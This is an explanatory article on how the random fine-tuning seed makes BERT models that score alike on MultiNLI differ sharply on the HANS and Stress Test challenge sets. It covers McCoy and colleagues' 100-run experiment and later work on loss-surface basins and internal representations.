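# How much natural language inference models differ on challenge sets when only the random seed changes

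## Inference tests, challenge sets and random seeds

Language models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, can score almost the same on an ordinary test but very differently on a test of one particular weakness. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 such models, with the same architecture, starting point and training set. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary data, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence pair ranged from 0% to 66%.

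### The task and its training data

The models in that experiment perform natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. The model picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him." *Contradiction* means that the hypothesis must be false if the premise is true, as with "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me." *Neutral* covers all other cases. "I live in Carrollton" is neutral toward "I have a house in Carrollton" because a person who lives there may or may not have a house there.

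All three examples come from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced it as a general test of language understanding. It has 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, so the three labels are equally common. Four more workers then labeled every pair in the evaluation data, and a majority of the five votes decided the official label.

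Only five of the ten genres have training pairs. The *matched* evaluation sets draw on those five genres and the *mismatched* sets on the other five. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) used this division to test how well systems handled unfamiliar sources. Matched data are in-distribution, meaning they were produced in the same way as the training data. Mismatched data have premises from different sources, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way, so a shortcut that works on one set will probably work on the other. The official test labels are not public, so most researchers report accuracy on the matched development set, which serves as a test set as long as they keep it out of training.

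### What a fine-tuning seed changes

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google language model at the center of these experiments. BERT learns in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it processes 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia and trains on two tasks that need no human labels. In one task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, the model predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first in its source, as it does half the time. Google released the resulting checkpoint, a saved set of weights, for anyone to use. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million weights.

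Fine-tuning adapts that checkpoint to a task such as NLI. The premise and the hypothesis enter as one sequence with a special marker in front, and BERT computes for the marker a vector C of 768 numbers that stands for the pair as a whole. A new layer, the classifier, holds a matrix W with 768 weights for each of the three labels. Multiplying C by W gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

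probabilities = softmax(CWᵀ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting W and all of BERT's weights together, one small batch of examples at a time, usually for three passes through the data.

W contains 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, about one in every 48,000, and these are the only weights that start without a pretrained value. The fine-tuning seed determines the small random numbers that initially fill W and the order of the training examples. A run is one complete training with one seed. In the 100-run experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the pretrained checkpoint, the training pairs and the rest of the training recipe fixed, so every run had the same information about English.

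### How HANS works

A challenge set is a test set that researchers build to expose one suspected weakness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether NLI models rely on three heuristics. These are shortcuts that usually give the right label on the training data but fail in general. Each leads a model to answer "entailment" because the words of the hypothesis already occur in the premise.

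| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair where it is right | Pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
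| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. To separate them, McCoy and colleagues made sure no hypothesis in the lexical overlap pairs was an unbroken stretch of its premise and no hypothesis in the subsequence pairs was a constituent.

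They had reason to expect these shortcuts. In the MNLI training set they counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Even the 261 overstate the evidence against lexical overlap, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" against "I care"). A model can get those right with another shortcut, by treating a missing negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702 from which a model could learn that word order matters even when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Because so few pairs bear on the heuristic, a model can fit MNLI about equally well with or without it.

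HANS contains 30 subcases, ten for each of three heuristics. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the other five. Each subcase has its own sentence template, and a program filled in each template to make 1,000 sentence pairs, for 30,000 in all. One template pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with "The actor ran," which does not follow. The vocabulary keeps every sentence plausible, so a model cannot use an implausible sentence such as "The books read the students" as a clue to the answer. Where a subcase depends on a particular use of a verb, the verb is used that way at least 50 times in the MNLI training set.

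HANS has two labels instead of MNLI's three. If the judge helped the actor, it is unclear whether "The actor helped the judge" is neutral or a contradiction, since the actor might have helped too. McCoy and colleagues therefore merged those two labels into *non-entailment*. To score a model, they took the most likely of its three labels and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is 50%. A model that always follows the heuristics also gets 50% overall, with 100% on the subcases where they hold and 0% on the rest, so the scores on the two halves are far more informative than the total. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

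The BERT model in that first HANS paper scored 0% on subject-object swaps, where one sentence has the doctors visiting the lawyer and the other has the lawyer visiting the doctors. It scored 39% on sentences with "and", another lexical overlap subcase. The paper gave one figure for BERT on each subcase, with no estimate of how much a different seed might have changed it.

### The Stress Test

A year before HANS, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted the mistakes of a strong pre-BERT model on MNLI by apparent cause and wrote programs to generate large numbers of pairs for six of the causes. The pairs fall into three classes: competence items, which require a piece of reasoning; distraction items, which add irrelevant words; and noise items, which contain typing errors.

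| Kind of item | Class | How the program makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Competence | Replaces one word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story" |
| Numerical reasoning | Competence | Changes a quantity or puts "more than" or "less than" before it: 350 pounds of cement becomes "less than 750 pounds" |
| Word overlap | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
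| Negation | Distraction | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times |
| Spelling errors | Noise | Swaps neighboring letters ("teh") or substitutes a neighboring key |

Each distraction item joins a sentence to a statement that is necessarily true. This does not change the sentence's truth conditions, so the correct label stays the same, and Naik and colleagues could convert the whole MNLI development set without relabeling any pairs. The antonym set has 1,561 pairs from the matched data and 1,734 from the mismatched data, all labeled contradiction. The 7,596 numerical pairs start from sentences in algebra problems. A program makes an entailed hypothesis by changing a number and adding "more than" or "less than" as appropriate, and it makes a neutral pair by swapping the premise and hypothesis of an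 entailed pair. The Stress Test keeps all three labels, so chance accuracy is 33%.

The Stress Test's "word overlap" items can be confused with HANS because of their name. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, which can lead models to wrongly predict "entailment". The Stress Test items *reduce* the overlap by adding words that the premise lacks, and the models that Naik and colleagues tested shifted toward wrongly predicting "neutral".

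### Instability in ordinary scores and on challenge sets

Researchers knew that the random seed could make fine-tuning unstable before anyone tested 100 models on HANS. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted several times and kept the model with the best development score. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) then measured the effect over 2,100 runs in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE, an older entailment dataset with 2,500 training pairs, and 0.28 points on a set of 67,000 sentences from movie reviews. Some runs on the small datasets failed, scoring close to a model that always guesses the most common label. Initial classifier weights and example order contributed about equally to the variation.

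Newer work found an equally sharp contrast. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 18.22 percentage points on the SuperGLUE benchmark's version of RTE and 0.07 on QQP, a dataset with 364,000 training pairs of questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang call these figures "variance", but their formula takes a square root. In the published version, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) used ten seeds and got 16.67 and 0.06. The extra seeds mattered more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the figure rose from 0.24 to 7.35. One badly failed run among ten would produce a jump of about that size.

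The trouble appears mostly on small datasets, but size alone does not explain it. The GLUE benchmark's version of RTE has almost exactly as many training pairs as SuperGLUE's, but its five-seed figure was only 0.47. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow traced the failures to an optimization problem in which the gradients, the signals training uses to adjust the weights, shrink toward zero and the model stops learning. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) likewise attributes the degenerate models that some seeds produce to flaws in the fine-tuning process that better practice can fix. The problem persists where people still use these models in the old way. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset averaged 69.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

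Bui and colleagues also measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same item. On WiC, a test of word meaning, accuracy varied by only 2.77 points, yet two RoBERTa runs agreed on just 80% of the items. They repeated the work with Llama 3.2-3B, a larger and more recent model, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. Accuracy then varied less on most tasks, but agreement on individual items did not improve as broadly. These results suggest that similar accuracy is weak evidence that two runs have learned the same thing.

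In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with ten seeds each. Accuracy hardly changed between seeds on the matched and mismatched sets of MNLI, a large inference dataset, or on SNLI, an older one that uses image captions. But the best and worst runs differed by about 10 points on the numerical items of the Stress Test and by about 4 points on HANS as a whole. The HANS figure is an average over 30 subcases, which hides most of the variation within them.

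This second problem, in which only the challenge sets show a difference, is much harder to deal with. A failed run on RTE has a poor development score, so a researcher can discard it and train again, as Devlin and colleagues did. This does not work on MNLI, because a model that has learned to use word order can get the same development score as one that has not.

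## One hundred BERT models that agree on MultiNLI and differ on HANS

A researcher who compares two architectures on a challenge set needs to know whether a difference comes from the architectures or from chance. Most studies of fine-tuned BERT could not separate the two because they used only one run, or at most ten. McCoy and colleagues posted their 100-run experiment in November 2019 and published it a year later at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models. They started every run from bert-base-uncased, the BERT-base checkpoint that ignores capitalization, and fine-tuned it with Google's code for three passes through the MNLI training set. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues also released the weights of all 100 models.

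### Agreement on MultiNLI

Accuracy on the matched development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The set has 9,815 pairs, so the best run got only about 118 more pairs right than the worst. The seed spread, the standard deviation of a score across runs that differ only in seed, was less than half a percentage point.

The runs also agreed on most individual pairs, with two runs giving the same label to 93.1% of them on average. Two models with 84% accuracy that made mistakes independently would agree on at most 73% (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), so these runs mostly made the same mistakes. All 100 runs labeled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. A single run gets about 1,570 pairs wrong, so about a third of its mistakes are on pairs that every run got wrong.

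Some of those 526 pairs probably have the wrong official label. One premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes that figure to a report the premise never mentions, but the pair is labeled entailment. Other pairs require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. In a few, the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise but does not follow from it. For example, one premise has a character leave behind a mare called Whitebelly and borrow a horse called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 runs got this pair wrong, including those that later did best on the swapped sentences in HANS. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a good HANS score may not show a general command of word order.

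Two runs gave different labels to about 677 pairs on average, more than five times the largest gap between any two runs in the number of right answers. Each run was right on some pairs that the other got wrong, so the differences mostly canceled out in the accuracy figures. On each of eight pairs, exactly 50 of the 100 runs were right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these pairs lie close to a boundary between labels that is in roughly the same place for all the runs.

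### Accuracy in the six HANS categories

The 30 subcases of HANS form six equal categories, one for each combination of heuristic and correct answer. The table shows accuracy in percent across the 100 runs.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84 | 85 | 84 | 0 |
| HANS, entailed: lexical overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, entailed: subsequence | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
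| HANS, entailed: constituent | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Every run did well where the heuristics give the right answer, and on average every category where they give the wrong one came out far below the chance level of 50%. So the typical run relied heavily on the shortcuts. How heavily depended on the seed, above all in the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where the best run had eleven times as many right answers as the worst. (In the first version of the paper the range for this category was 6% to 54%.)

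The next table breaks the three non-entailed categories into their 15 subcases, starting with the one that varied most. The second sentence does not follow from the first in any of them.

| Subcase (heuristic) | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap) | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
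| Subject-object swap (overlap) | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| "And" (overlap) | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Relative clause (overlap) | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" (constituent) | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
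| Clause after a verb (constituent) | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject (subsequence) | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| Relative clause on the subject (subsequence) | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 0 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
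| Adverb (constituent) | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 0 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Opening clause without a comma (subsequence) | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 2 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Clause as object, without "that" (subsequence) | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
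| Passive (overlap) | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" (constituent) | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Or" (constituent) | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortened relative clause (subsequence) | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

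In each of the top five rows, the best run beat chance and the worst scored 14% or less. Four of these subcases belong to lexical overlap, the category McCoy and colleagues concentrated on. The fifth, clauses after "if" and "unless", belongs to the constituent category. Accuracy on this subcase ranged from 14% to 70%, but accuracy on the whole category ranged only from 3% to 24%, because the average includes other subcases on which every run did badly.

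A model could reach 50% accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS by answering at random, so comparing pairs with the same kind of premise is more informative than comparing accuracy with chance. HANS also pairs "The tourists by the actor called the authors" with "The tourists called the authors," which does follow. Every run labeled at least 98% of such pairs as entailment. When the hypothesis put the nouns in the wrong roles, the worst run still labeled 96% of pairs as entailment, while the best run labeled 24% that way. Both kinds of hypothesis have five words, all taken from the premise, so a model cannot tell them apart by word overlap or length. This is good evidence that the seed changed how much the models used word order, and not just their general preference for one label.

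### Failures that every run shares

The seed made little difference on the subcases with the lowest accuracy. On five of them, even the best of the 100 runs scored 5% or less. One of the five tests passives, for which HANS again has an entailed counterpart, where the tourists who supported the authors in the premise also support them in the hypothesis. The runs answered "entailment" to at least 99% of the entailed pairs and at least 96% of the non-entailed ones, so their nearly perfect accuracy on the entailed passives came from answering "entailment" to almost every passive pair.

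The first HANS paper, by McCoy and colleagues, reported one BERT run, which scored 0% on both passives and subject-object swaps. Readers could not have known from that run alone that only the passive result was reliable for BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI in this way. None of the 100 later runs scored above 4% on passives, but the zero on swaps was a low score in a range that reached 66%. The original run also scored 16% on non-entailed lexical overlap as a whole, about one standard deviation below the mean of the later runs. With another seed it might have scored 40% or 50%, and the paper would have given a rather different picture of BERT.

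In the first HANS paper, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen attributed BERT's score of zero on subject-object swaps to the training data. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so they concluded that the data did not make clear how that knowledge bears on inference. The 100 runs support a weaker version of this explanation. A few runs learned to apply the knowledge from exactly the same training pairs, so MNLI must contain some evidence for it, but too little to bring every run to the same result.

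Some of the shared failures are on sentences that also mislead people. In an experiment that the first HANS paper cites, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then answered that Jerry had played the violin. This could make the models' errors on opening clauses without a comma more understandable, but not their errors on passives or their inference of B from "A or B."

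### How averaging hides the variation

A single overall HANS score conceals nearly all of this. The six categories are the same size, so the average run's total is the plain average of the six means:

(96 + 99 + 99 + 28 + 5 + 13) / 6 = 56.7%

Suppose one run scores 5% on non-entailed lexical overlap and another scores 55%, and both are average on everything else. Their totals are 52.8% and 61.2%. The 50-point difference shrinks to 50 / 6 = 8.3 points in the total, and both models look slightly better than a model that always follows the heuristics, which gets 50%. The whole 66-point range on subject-object swaps, a single subcase, can move the total by only 2.2 points.

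When a study finds a gap of a few points on HANS as a whole, as Zhou, Nie and colleagues did with ten seeds, the gap in one category may be up to six times as large. For example, a 4-point difference in the overall score is compatible with a 24-point difference on non-entailed lexical overlap.

Averaging the five subcases *within* that category loses much less, and the reason is informative. Their standard deviations are 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. If accuracy on the five varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be

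√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 = 6.4 points

and if all five rose and fell in perfect step it would be

(17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1) / 5 = 13 points.

The observed figure is 12, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.8. A run that did well on swaps generally also did well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and". This probably reflects one underlying difference between the runs, in how far they take account of who does what to whom. Unrelated quirks of the five sentence templates would not produce this correlation.

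### Earlier results on artificial tasks

Changing the random seed had already produced similar differences in small networks trained on artificial data. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to replace each input symbol with three symbols from a set specific to that symbol. The training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats. A network that had learned only the replacement rule would have handled longer inputs and repeated symbols.

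All 50 runs scored between 99.73% and 99.88% on inputs like those in training. On inputs of 11 to 15 symbols, they scored from 0.15% to 97.60%, with a mean of 32%. The run that scored 97.60% was the worst of the 50 on repeated symbols, at 45.70%. Across all runs, scores on these two tests had a correlation of −0.71, whereas scores on the lexical overlap subcases of HANS rose together.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested which of two grammatical rules recurrent networks learn for forming questions. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary. Both turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" For "My walrus that will eat can giggle," English requires moving "can," but the simpler rule moves "will." The training set contained no questions formed from sentences of that kind,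 so it fitted both rules equally well. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks for each of six architectures on each of two small fragments of English, 1,200 in all, and checked which auxiliary each network put first.

Accuracy often varied widely among networks with the same architecture. Most of the LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with attention scored low, but one was nearly perfect. The plain GRUs wrongly moved the first auxiliary almost every time, so similar results across seeds don't show that a model has learned the right rule.

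The largest of these experiments, in *Memorize or generalize?* by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), used 50,000 networks. Each learned eight arbitrary tables that map one three-bit string to another, and then 64 tasks that apply two tables in a row. Liška and colleagues held back two inputs from each combined task. A network that had learned to chain the tables would get these right, but the average accuracy on them was 19.6%, and only a small minority of networks did well. They then took the initial weights of one of the best networks and one of the worst, and trained from each set 1,000 more times. The two sets of results looked alike, so in this task the order of the training examples mattered and the initial weights did not.

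The seed also had a large effect on models trained on MNLI, so the instability does not depend on leaving out certain inputs on purpose, as all of these other training sets did. MNLI's crowdworkers wrote ordinary sentences with no such plan, but they happened to produce very few pairs that count against the lexical overlap heuristic.

### The local-minima explanation

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the loss surface. The surface is like a landscape whose height is the loss, with a separate direction for each of BERT's 110 million weights. Training moves downhill until it settles near a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads up. They conjecture that the surface has many equally attractive minima, some corresponding to models that use word order and others to models that ignore it. Where a run ends up would then depend on its starting weights and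 the order of its training examples.

This would explain the main result, since a model that ignores word order loses almost nothing on MNLI. But "equally attractive" may go too far if it means that runs are equally likely to end in either kind of minimum, because accuracy on subject-object swaps averages only 19%. The minima seem to be about equally good on MNLI, and the ones that ignore word order seem easier to reach.

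Later tests examined the loss surface of the same 100 models, which the original experiment had not done. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that do well on lexical overlap were in a separate basin from those that do badly.

If the conjecture is right, there are two ways to make runs more alike. One is to give the model a stronger inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. This has a risk, as the plain GRUs show, because a strong preference for the wrong rule also makes runs agree. The other way is to train on data that cover more kinds of sentences, so that fewer minima produce models that get those sentences wrong.

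Later work on the question task supports the idea that data can determine which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small Transformers, the type of network BERT is, with 50 seeds on each version of the data. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy some sentences unchanged. Every run was perfect in-distribution. When none of the copied sentences had a clause inside the subject, as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" has, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule for questions. When all the copied sentences had one, the runs strongly favored the correct rule. The seed mattered most when the data were mixed. Some runs then settled on the correct rule and scored 100% on the test sentences, some settled on the wrong one and scored 0%, and others kept swinging between the two during training, so their results depended partly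 on when training stopped.

McCoy and colleagues also argue, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, that children hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar, which suggests that humans have stronger inductive biases than BERT. The comparison is loose, partly because the experiment did not measure how much people differ from one another, and we can't infer this from the crowdworkers' average of 76% on HANS. That average also excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who made mistakes on simple control questions. People also learn what follows from what over years of ordinary life, while these models had to learn the meaning of "entailment" from MNLI alone, so human agreement may be due as much to better evidence as to stronger biases.

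### What the design leaves open

The classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples both changed in every run, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Liška and colleagues could separate the two because they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights. The experiment also covers only one model size, one training set and one training recipe, so its figures may not hold for other models, including other versions of BERT.

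The ranges also depend on the number of runs, because the gap between the best and worst run can only grow as runs are added, while the standard deviation stabilizes. An outcome that occurs once in 100 seeds has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and a 10% chance in ten. The 66% score on subject-object swaps may be such a rare outcome, since the mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 17 points. This training procedure can produce a score that high, but a researcher who trains one model should expect a much lower one.

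All 100 runs began from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the experiment measures only the variation that arises after pretraining. McCoy and colleagues expected the models to differ even more if each had also been pretrained separately.

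## Two groups of solutions among the hundred models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses the 100 released models to examine whether runs that do well on lexical overlap lie in a different region of the loss surface from runs that do badly, as McCoy and colleagues' local-minima conjecture would suggest.

Research on image classifiers suggested that the 100 BERT models would not split into two groups. Image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint usually ended up in a single region of low loss, where averaging two models' weights produced a model that worked about as well as either. The BERT models were also fine-tuned from a single checkpoint.

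### Measuring the barrier between two models

A model's weights form a list in a fixed order, so a researcher can mix two models by averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists, the possible mixtures form a straight line between them:

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

At α = 1 the mixture is model A, at α = 0 it is model B, and at α = 0.5 it is the average of the two. The mixtures are not trained further. Juneja and colleagues measured the mixture's loss on 512 MNLI development pairs at every 0.1 step of α. Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays low all along the line between them ("mode" means a minimum of the loss).

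The barrier height is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two models' own losses:

BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)) ]

A toy network with two weights shows how averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. The network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, and should double it. The weights (1, 2), (1.25, 1.6) and (−1, −2) all do this perfectly. The loss is the squared error on the input 1. Halfway between (1, 2) and (1.25, 1.6), the output is 1.125 × 1.8 = 2.025 and the loss is 0.0006, so there is almost no barrier. Halfway between (1, 2) and (−1, −2), both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is 4.

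The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) compute the same function, so a barrier alone does not prove that two models behave differently. Large networks have similar redundancies. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. Juneja and colleagues used an algorithm to match neurons between runs within each attention head, a component that controls which words in the input affect one another. The neurons already matched without reordering, so this redundancy probably does not explain the barriers, although the algorithm could have missed a better match.

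Barrier height has a blind spot, because it compares each mixture only with the two ends of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier height is zero, but going from one dip to the other still means climbing 0.10. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the *convexity gap* as the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

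CG(A, B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)), with β and γ from 0 to 1

In this example it is 0.10. They treat models as sharing a basin when the gaps between them are small.

### Which models connect

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five runs that scored best on non-entailed lexical overlap and the five that scored worst. Runs within each group connected to one another, but on lines from a good run to a bad one, the MNLI loss tended to rise in the middle. This barrier appears on ordinary MNLI data, where all the runs have nearly the same accuracy.

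They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models and applied spectral clustering, a method that groups items by the distances between them. The clustering, which used no HANS data, produced one group of 88 models and one of 12. The table gives each group's mean score in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. Its last two rows come from a second set of models, trained on paraphrase data.

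| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

None of the 12 models scored above about 16% on non-entailed lexical overlap. A model's position between the two groups predicted its score much better than sharpness did. Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly, and according to a long-disputed theory, models in flatter minima generalize better. When Juneja and colleagues used 256 MNLI pairs instead of 512, the absolute correlation between position and HANS score fell to 0.65, but every model stayed in the same group.

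A model's group accounts for only about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap scores. The variance between the groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² = 44, and the average variance within them is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² = 108. The split identifies a set of especially poor runs, but it doesn't explain why one run in the larger group scores 20% and another 50%. A model's exact position explains more, because models in the larger group that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one.

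The larger group does worse on non-entailed constituent pairs, such as "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" paired with "The actor slept." Juneja and colleagues think this is because the constituent heuristic requires some grammar, since a model must recognize which words form a unit. On their account, the larger group has learned about sentence structure and relies on it too much, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. The opposite results on the two kinds of pair suggest that the groups don't differ only in how reluctant they are to answer "entailment", because the more reluctant group should then do better on both.

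But the description of the smaller group is probably too strong. Constituent pairs also have every word of the hypothesis in the premise, so a model that checked only for shared words would fail them all and have no advantage there. The advantage is also small in absolute terms, since no run scored above 24% on constituent pairs.

### Paraphrases and grammatical judgments

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on QQP, a dataset for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. They fine-tuned 100 more BERT models with different seeds and tested them on PAWS-QQP, a challenge set of questions with rearranged words. In one pair, the first question is how Perth is better than Melbourne, and the second is how Melbourne is better than Perth. The models again formed two groups with barriers between them.

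The link to the challenge set is much weaker here. The groups' F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, differ by only 1.2 points on PAWS-QQP, compared with a 20.5-point gap in accuracy on HANS. They also differ by 0.7 points on QQP, which is seven times the standard deviation within the larger group. QQP scores predicted the convexity gaps better than PAWS-QQP scores, and Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the groups. So the replication is good evidence that BERT runs can form separate groups, but not that the groups differ greatly in their use of word order.

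A third test used CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences from linguistics papers. One of 48 models was separated from all the others, and it did best on sentences from papers with no sentences in the training set. One model is not enough to establish a pattern.

### Where the models differ internally

The barriers show that the good and bad runs have different weights, but not which parts of the network produce the different answers. To find those parts, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues) uses two methods to compare the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap.

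The first was model stitching, which runs an input through the early layers of one model and then through the remaining layers of another. If the combination still works, the second model can use what the first has computed. Researchers often train a small connecting layer between the two parts, but Brown and colleagues passed the first part's output to the second unchanged. Joining any two models at an early layer caused almost no loss of MNLI accuracy. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, combinations of a good run and a bad one lost considerable accuracy, while combinations of two good runs or two bad runs still lost almost none.

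The second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the numbers that two models compute for the same inputs at a given layer:

CKA(f, g) = ‖C_fg‖² / (‖C_ff‖ × ‖C_gg‖)

C_fg holds the covariance between every feature of model f and every feature of model g, and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of C's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers match apart from rotation and scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. On MNLI sentences, the good and bad runs were similar in the early layers and diverged in the late ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that all the runs build generally useful features in their earlier layers and use a heuristic or a syntactic strategy only in their final layers.

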